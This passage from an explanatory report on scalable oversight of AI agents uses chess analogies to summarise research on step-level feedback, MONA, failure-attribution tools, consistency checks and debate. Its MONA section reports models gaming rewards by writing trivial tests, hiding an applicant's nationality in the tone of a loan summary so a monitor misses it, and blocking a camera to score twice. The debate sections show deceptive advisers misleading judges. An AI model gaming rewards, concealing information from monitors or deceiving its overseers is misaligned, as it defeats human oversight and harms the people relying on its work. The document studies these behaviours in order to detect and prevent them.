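The sacrifice at move 20 in the earlier example is such a step. It wins if an engine plays the rest of the game, but a club player would usually lose from there and would rather trade queens and draw. If the developer successfully trains the engine on the club player's marks, the engine will trade queens. Its expected score from that position will fall from 1 to 0.5, but the process reward model will score the change as an improvement.

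Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of misunderstanding in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. An agent had to cross a small grid with cliffs, and a simulated labeller compared its routes based on how often it expected the agent to move at random. When the agent never moved at random and the labeller knew this, training produced an average return of 7.92. When the labeller wrongly expected random moves 10 percent of the time, the return fell to 3.49, and at 30 percent it fell to 1.71. A labeller who expects random moves prefers routes far from the cliffs, even though this agent could safely walk along the edge.

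Overestimating the agent also did harm. When half the agent's moves were random, labels that assumed a flawless agent gave −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the true error rate. But an agent that erred 10 percent of the time did better with a labeller who thought it never erred than with one who knew its true error rate.

A second experiment shows that people's expectations do affect their labels. Participants watched a video of a self-driving car that either drove well or drifted and crashed. They then compared pairs of other drives, all legal, with one faster and one more cautious drive in each pair. Those who saw the crash favoured the cautious drives more often than those who saw the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group and only the answers they were extremely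 confident about.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers a representative sample of what the agent can do before they start. That might stop the club player from assuming the engine will misplay the sacrifice. The player would still have to decide whether this particular sacrifice works, and could approve every strange move because the engine made it.

### Weak labels on chess puzzles

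A strong agent might not copy a weak reviewer's mistakes if it can already do better. Burns and colleagues tested this with chess puzzles, which have known solutions. They had a small language model choose moves in 50,000 Lichess puzzles, then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those choices.

When supervisor and student were close in size, the student could recover more than 40 percent of the gap. With the smallest supervisors it recovered almost nothing, and for any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Training through a series of intermediate models, each labelling puzzles for the next, worked better than one large step. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some strong students solve fewer puzzles than the same models did without it.

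The researchers also trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only. The models improved overall, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. So labels can fail to help on hard problems even when every label is right.

In the newer study *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) got better results by discarding doubtful labels. They trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activity whether its chosen move was correct. They then trained students only on the moves that this network rated most likely to be correct. The students were Qwen3 and OLMo2 language models, each supervised by the smallest model in its family.

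| Training labels | Qwen3-14B solves | OLMo2-13B solves |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model's moves, puzzles chosen at random | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Weak model's moves, where it reported most confidence | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| Weak model's moves, where the network trusted them most | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Correct moves | 39.9% | 54.5% |
| *The weak model itself* | *6.9%* | *28.5%* |

The Qwen3 student did better with filtered labels than with correct ones. Correct moves for the same puzzles worked almost as well (43.6 percent), so the gain came mainly from the filter selecting useful puzzles. Training through a chain of intermediate models raised the score to 48.2 percent. The OLMo2 student recovered only half the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure.

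A supervisor that solves 7 percent of puzzles can train a student that solves 38 percent, even without a filter. The student evidently had considerable chess ability already. None of the models solved any puzzles in this test before training, though, so part of what they learned from the labels may have been how to give an answer in the expected form.

Human reviewers can't use the same filter, because it reads the supervisor's internal activity. The nearest equivalent is to keep only the marks reviewers say they are confident in. But the largest Qwen3 student did worse with labels chosen by reported confidence than with randomly chosen ones. The internal-activity filter also needs some puzzles with known solutions to learn from, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not test it on the steps of a longer piece of reasoning. In both studies the supervisors were programs, whose mistakes may be harder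 to imitate than a person's.

### Leaving the judgement to the result

Outcome feedback avoids all these problems because nobody has to judge a step. It is the natural choice for chess, where the developer cares about the result of the game. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human reviewer by learning from the results of its own games.

Training a model on whether its final answer was right does not always work, even in chess. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes a language model that explains its solutions to puzzles. This training helped on beginner and intermediate puzzles, but on expert puzzles it helped less or made the model worse. One suggested reason is that the model's written reasoning doesn't capture why the hard solutions work, so rewarding a correct answer reinforces reasoning that contributed little to it.

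Mathematics has a similar problem, because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues compared two sets of outcome labels for the same solutions. One set came from checking the final answer, the other from a large process reward model that could reject a solution for faulty reasoning even when its answer was correct. Reward models trained on the second set were noticeably better, and those trained on step labels from the same large model were better still.

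Most agent tasks are worse suited to outcome feedback than either of these, because the measured result is only a proxy for what the developer wants. An agent may score well by taking a shortcut, and if the shortcut takes several steps, each one can look harmless to a reviewer.

### Approving steps before the result is known

Such shortcuts are the best argument for having overseers approve individual steps, even when the agent is more capable than they are. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in which the agent gains nothing from a plan unless its overseer can see the point of each step. The agent proposes a step, the overseer scores how useful it looks for the rest of the task, and training applies the score to that step alone.

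In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, later rewards also strengthen the steps that led to them. The agent chooses a step a to maximise

immediate reward of a + expected sum of all later rewards

whereas under MONA it maximises

immediate reward of a + overseer's approval of a

The overseer does not have to detect the shortcut. If the first half looks no better than honest work, it gets no extra approval, and training never credits it with the reward from the second half.

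The researchers tested this in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for valid tests and for passing them, but not for testing thoroughly. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it came to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

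In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than the finances alone would allow, yet a monitor almost never detected any mention of nationality. The model had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A reviewer could approve every sentence of such a summary without noticing the decisive feature. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

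Both training methods used the same step scores in these experiments. Step-level feedback therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts if training can still credit earlier steps with rewards from later ones.

The third setting was a grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. It could score twice by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the published results for a neural-network agent. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent used the trick 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. In a simpler version of this world, Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the approval scores. Even with large errors, they could find a setting that gave good performance without the trick, although the agent sometimes had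 to look a few steps ahead. They did not test an overseer with a consistent bias.

The approval must not depend on what happened next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the hidden use of nationality came back. This is also a reason to have human reviewers judge steps before they see how a task ended, since a reviewer who approves steps because the agent succeeded is giving outcome feedback.

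MONA gives up some good steps, such as the sacrifice at move 20, because the agent won't learn to take a step unless the overseer can see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its value surprised the experts. How much the agent loses depends on how the overseer judges steps. The safest overseer asks whether a step would help if they had to finish the task themselves, and would reject the sacrifice. A more permissive overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next, and would approve the sacrifice only after working out why it wins. This approach lets the agent exceed human performance to some extent, since people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised.

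An agent trained with MONA can still gain from a single step that looks better than it is, or from a persuasive explanation that wins undeserved approval. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. In 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and recommended it mainly for future agents whose misbehaviour people could no longer detect.

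Heath replaced the perfect approval scores in the grid world with scores from a trained model, which is closer to what a developer would have. The best resulting agent never used the camera trick, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It may have needed more training, since it had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Neither study used human overseers, so nobody has measured how much ability an agent would lose if its approval came from people who were worse at the task.

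## Tools that help reviewers find the steps that matter

Training on a reviewer's approval only helps if the reviewer can tell good steps from bad ones, and a reviewer who is worse than the agent will often need help with that. The most direct way to help is to replace a step with a different one and have the agent play many rollouts from each version. If the agent succeeds much less often after the replacement, the reviewer can tell that the original step mattered without understanding why.

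### The price of rerunning a task

Suppose an agent would succeed 50 percent of the time after its own step and 60 percent of the time after the alternative. With n rollouts from each version, the standard error of the measured difference (roughly, how far luck tends to throw it off) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.6 × 0.4 / n) = 0.7 / √n

Researchers usually trust a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. For a difference of 0.1, that takes about 200 rollouts from each version. A log with 40 steps and one alternative at each has 80 versions to play out, so it needs about 16,000 rollouts. In the software-repair set-up that Zhang cited, one attempt used about 131,000 tokens. A rollout from a typical step would repeat about half of an attempt, so analysing one such log would take about a billion tokens.

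The results would still contain mistakes. By chance, a true ten-point difference would fall below the threshold about half the time, and if none of the 40 alternatives made any difference, about two would appear to make one.

Large differences take far fewer rollouts to detect. Telling 50 percent from 90 percent takes only about nine from each version. A developer could therefore play ten rollouts from every version, then 200 from each version of the five steps with the widest gaps, for a total of 2,800. This will find most blunders, but the first round will often miss a step worth ten points because the standard error in that round is about 22 points.

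The developer can also measure the agent's success rate before and after each step, without testing alternatives. The change estimates the step's advantage under the agent's own play, and measuring it takes 41 starting points instead of 80 versions. But if the agent makes the same choice nearly every time at that point, the two rates will be almost equal, however bad the choice is. For example, the agent that always edited a settings file without opening it would appear to have made no mistake at that step.

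Proposing alternatives avoids this only if one of them is good. The agent's alternatives may all rest on the same misconception, and a weaker reviewer may not think of the right step either. The agent will then fail equally often with every version of the step, and the reviewer may wrongly conclude that the step didn't matter.

Some steps can't be repeated. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. A developer who runs the agent on a copy of the computer can restore the file, but can't undo the email's effect on the person who read it.

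Sometimes no replacement would help, because the fault lies outside the agent's choices. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger for software agents and a user study in which people worked on failures of this kind. In one, an agent tried to fix a library for reading spreadsheet files, but a bug in the surrounding program stopped it from applying its changes. Rerunning the task from any step would have failed the same way.

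### Cheaper ways to rank the steps

Several methods from 2026 rank the steps of a log without playing any rollouts. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* takes its signal from the training that produced the agent. Reinforcement learning makes some actions more likely and others less likely, so the method compares the trained model with an earlier version, called the reference model:

progress advantage = β × log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

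Here π(a|s) is the probability that the trained model takes action a in state s, π_ref(a|s) is the corresponding probability for the reference model, and β is a positive constant that reflects how strongly training kept the two models alike. An action scores 1.39β if training raised its probability from 10 to 40 percent, and −1.39β if training lowered it from 40 to 10 percent.

The researchers prove that this score equals the action's advantage if the trained model is the best possible one for its training objective. They concede that outsiders can hardly test whether a real model meets that condition. The score's usefulness also depends on the reference model. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the researchers used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. With the true reference model, they picked a successful attempt every time, but with a related public model they beat random choice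 by only 4.1 percentage points. Companies rarely publish the intermediate versions of their models, though a developer reviewing its own agent would have them.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, use failed logs in which nobody has marked the decisive step. They run the logs through an open language model and record its internal activity at each step. Most steps are ordinary, even in a failed log, so the method learns what they have in common and gives a high score to any step that fits that pattern badly.

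That score alone tends to pick out steps that come after the mistake. In one log, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page, and its later attempts to recover looked stranger than the click. The method therefore passes some of each step's score back to the earlier steps it seems to depend on. It estimates this dependence from the language model's attention to those earlier steps. This is a statistical version of tracing back from a failed test. The main calculation needs no step labels, but the researchers used some to choose the method's settings.

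*ReCast* also uses a language model's internal activity, but trains a small network on labelled failures to separate decisive steps from the rest. The table shows how often each method's first choice matched the human label in the Who&When logs. The long logs are the ones from Magentic-One.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a step at random | 16% | 6% |
| AgenTracer, a model trained on replayed failures and planted errors | 37% | 21% |
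| *ReCast* | 45% | 33% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 48% | 34% |
| Best result from asking a frontier model | 52% | 39% |

Progress advantage came close to AgenTracer on the long logs. The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, in which Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models to name the step. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs and Opus 4.8 on the long ones. On these figures, the specialised methods may be cheaper than asking a very good model, but they are not clearly more accurate. The comparison is rough because the studies tested different parts of the dataset. Zheng's percentages for long logs are also consistent with a test set of only 28, where each log counts for 3.6 points, and picking the best of five models inflates the result.

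The models do poorly even when near misses count as correct. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also accepted answers up to three steps before the labelled one, but four recent models still averaged only 41 to 44 percent across seven sets of logs, and 13 to 23 percent on a set of difficult software tasks. The same paper has better evidence that finding the step is useful. The researchers gave failed agents repair hints written by the same program, changing only which step the program treated as critical. In all three settings tested, the agents did better when that step came from the paper's own method than when it came from a simpler one.

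### What the models may already contain

Zheng and colleagues investigated why models do so badly at naming the decisive step. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise decisive steps. Qwen 7B, a small model, named the correct step in short logs about 14 percent of the time with the best of three ways of asking. A probe on the same model was right 48 percent of the time. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

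The name is stronger than the evidence supports, because the probe learned from labelled logs, while the model that had to answer in words saw no examples. A probe could do well by learning what this dataset's annotators tend to blame, even if the model doesn't use that information.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers found parts of the model whose attention tended to focus on the decisive step, and fed the step those parts focused on into the parts that write the answer. The accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers rose to 30 percent on short logs, but only to 11 percent on long ones. So at least some of the information was in the model but wasn't being used in its answers. However, the researchers also used labelled logs to choose which parts to connect.

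### Where the test answers came from

All the scores in the table measure agreement with human experts' labels, which nobody checked by rerunning the task. In TraceElephant, where annotators' agreement on the step was 0.64, *ReCast* matched the label in 36 percent of logs from one system and 27 percent from another. Some of the mismatches may be due to annotators' mistakes.

*ReCast* was trained mostly on labels from other models. The researchers asked three models from different companies to identify the decisive step in 1,496 logs of failed runs. All the valid answers agreed in 766 logs, and two out of three agreed in another 346. People reviewed the other 384. If the three models share a bias, such as choosing the step with the first visible error message, *ReCast* will have learned it from labels that appear reliable because the models agreed.

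Another benchmark, Who&When Pro, has better-supported answers because each error was planted in a successful run, and only the runs that then failed were kept. On its text logs, *ReCast* found the planted step 91 percent of the time. It might find a smaller share of natural mistakes, because the logs averaged only about six steps, *ReCast* had trained on others from the same benchmark, and a planted error may stand out from the agent's own writing. Training doesn't fully explain the high score, because GPT-5.6 Luna, which hadn't trained on the benchmark, scored 64 percent there and at most 32 percent on the Who&When logs.

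A shortlist may help a human reviewer more than a single answer. On one of the two TraceElephant systems, *ReCast* ranked the labelled step first in 36 percent of logs and in its top five in 78 percent. The TraceElephant logs average 25 steps, so five random picks would include the labelled step about 20 percent of the time. A reviewer could closely read only the five listed steps, about a fifth of an average log, and the labelled step would usually be among them, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

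All of these methods look for the cause of a failure. Only progress advantage also gives a meaningful score in successful runs, where it was used to compare whole attempts, not to find the decisive step.

### Catching a contradiction

A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still show that a superior agent made a mistake. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested the chess engine Leela this way, using rules that any amateur can verify. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change who is winning, so the engine should evaluate the position the same way before and after. Its evaluation should also stay the same after swapping the colours of all the pieces and turning the board round, or after playing the move the engine rates best.

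In general, the reviewer needs a relation P between several inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If the inputs satisfy P and the model's answers f(x₁), f(x₂), … don't satisfy Q, at least one answer must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which one.

Leela was usually consistent. Its evaluation, which runs from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), changed by more than 0.1 after its own recommended move in 2.6 percent of 400,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.03 percent. At those rates, a reviewer who applied this check to one side's 60 moves would find one or two small contradictions per game, but a large one only about once in 55 games. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that deliberately searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

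In one large contradiction, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move it put Black's chances at 0. The move allowed White a mating attack. With the consistency check, a reviewer would know where to look and could follow the attack to work out that the first evaluation was wrong. In a quiet position, the reviewer might never be able to tell which evaluation was wrong.

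A model that makes the same mistake each time can still pass every consistency check, so these checks can flag possible mistakes but can't show that a step is sound. They might also work for software agents, since an agent's choice of repair shouldn't depend on the order in which a folder lists its files. But agents often have several equally good ways to do a task, so a different choice is weaker evidence of a mistake than a different evaluation of the same chess position.

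### Advisers who may be lying

Another way to help a weak reviewer is to provide stronger advisers, but the reviewer then has to decide whom to believe. Volunteers tried this in a game called Deception Chess, in which a weak player faces a chess program, advised by three stronger players. Two of the advisers secretly want the weak player to lose. The organiser hoped to run a series but completed only two games.

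The first player's strength was roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale, against 1500 to 1600 for the advisers and perhaps 1200 to 1300 for the program. The player won, but at the end was 70 percent sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had mostly suggested good moves early on to gain trust, and one argued the player out of an inferior queen move that the honest adviser had recommended. Later the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame, but the player refused because it looked suspicious.

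The second player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com, so the gap in skill was wider. At move 22 one of the liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time, took the rook, lost the queen and was checkmated 12 moves later. The organiser noticed that the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with a beginner. They had to appeal to general principles instead, which a liar can do as well as an honest adviser.

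One win and one loss reveal very little about how well people can use such advice, especially as neither player played without advisers for comparison. The second player was also unsure of chess notation and thought there was only one liar. But the first game does show that a good result is weak evidence of good judgement about advisers.

In *AI debate*, a related exercise, a chess player wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers about a single position. One recommended the better move and the other tried to mislead. All three readers, including one with a US rating of 2100, chose the deceptive adviser's move, which was only slightly worse. The weakest reader trusted the truthful adviser at first, but lost that trust because its main line was too long to check and seemed to hide something.

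In a second position, readers could question the advisers. One reader questioned both at length and ended up 75 percent confident in the deceptive one, whose suggested pawn move turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The reader asked about several replies to the move but never about the decisive one, a pawn capture that refuted it, because they had accepted the deceptive adviser's claim that the capture failed. Asking the honest adviser about that claim would have exposed the disagreement.

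### Debates and critics

Larger experiments have used language models in place of the chess players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two opposite claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, for example about whether supersonic airliners ever had a market. They chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the claims.

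Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. It didn't rise when a single model argued for a claim the researchers had assigned it (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). Accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when groups voted and confident members' votes counted more.

The improvement after a single debate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers deliberately recruited about half their judges from people who held a false belief about the topic. This group began below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so random guessing would also have raised its score. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put 57.6 percent only about one and a half standard errors above chance. The debate clearly moved people away from their mistakes, but it's less certain that they ended up more accurate than chance.

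Using a weaker AI model as the judge gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people judged 78.5 percent of claims about COVID-19 correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges.

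Debate also has to work better than simply asking a good model what it thinks. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies in which extra help gave human judges no overall advantage. In 2025, its researchers knew of no public test in which any oversight method beat letting people freely consult a frontier model. Carro's result doesn't overturn this, because the single adviser in that experiment had to defend its assigned claim, whether or not it was true.

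A critic who is free to agree may be more useful to a reviewer than one who must always object. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution and a second may agree or disagree with it. A reviewer can treat an objection from the second model as a warning because it could have agreed. If it always had to object, the mere existence of an objection would give the reviewer no information.

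Weak critics may be good enough to help reviewers find the steps that matter. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compared eight models at answering questions and critiquing answers, with a much stronger model judging both. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7 percent of questions correctly, but the judge agreed with 95.3 percent of its critiques. This supports the intuition that finding a fault is easier than finding a solution. However, a critic that rejects almost everything will also score well if most of the answers it sees are wrong. The comparison also won't reveal errors that both the judge and the critics miss.

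These debate experiments asked people to choose between two claims, not to find the faulty step in a long piece of work. Choosing is easier because someone has already picked out the point in dispute. *AgentStepper*'s user study did ask people to locate faults, but it had twelve participants, and the faults were bugs in the agent's program. An experiment closer to the reviewer's task would give people a long log and a critic that sometimes misidentifies the faulty step, and measure whether they find that step more often with the critic than alone.

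### What the reviewer has to trust

An engine that checks a game between two people did not choose the moves and has few of the players' blind spots, and much of its value comes from this independence. If an engine played the game, the reviewer can still check it with a different one. The freestyle teams did something similar when they compared several engines.

Tools for reading agents' logs are often not fully independent of the agents they check. Suppose an agent takes 100 wrong steps. If a tool's weaknesses are unrelated to the agent's and it catches 80 percent of errors, it would miss 20. A tool built from the same model as the agent might share the misconception behind 70 of the errors and miss all of them. If it caught 80 percent of the other 30, it would miss 76 in total. The two tools could score the same on a benchmark made from other agents' failures, so the developer would have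 no warning of the difference.

This risk is especially direct with progress advantage, which gives a high score to whatever training made more likely. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, ordinary training taught a model to hint at an applicant's nationality through its tone, so progress advantage would presumably give those hints high scores.

The score doesn't have to come from the agent's own model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* used a small Gemma model to predict which of another model's customer-service runs would succeed, and Gemma's scores did about as well as that model's own. For Qwen3.5-9B's runs, a successful run outscored a failed one 75 percent of the time with Gemma's scores and 72 percent with Qwen's own, a difference that means little with only 50 tasks. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so they are less independent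 of each other than a chess engine is of a grandmaster.

Rollouts rely less on a model's assessment, but they still rely on the test at the end. If the agent has found a way to pass the test without doing the task, rollouts will give the shortcut full credit. Consistency checks require the least trust, since the reviewer only has to accept the rule.

This suggests that, in scalable oversight, tools should do most of the work of noticing where something important happened. A wrong shortlist of five steps does little harm as long as the reviewer can look elsewhere. Tools can also judge whether a step was good when the developer can rerun the task and has a test that is hard to cheat. Otherwise, the verdict is only another model's opinion, and it should come from a model as unlike the agent as possible.

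Finding a better step works best when people and models both suggest alternatives. The agent and other models can propose many, and a person can add one that the models would not have tried. Comparing the alternatives with rollouts will reveal the bad ones, so it doesn't matter if the person is usually wrong.

Explanation is the hardest of the four to hand over to a tool. A tool can draft an explanation, but a person should then test it on slightly different cases, as Press and Golubev did with their chess motifs. People also have to decide what the final test should measure. In a software task, that may include things no tool was told to look for, such as whether the user wanted the old files kept.
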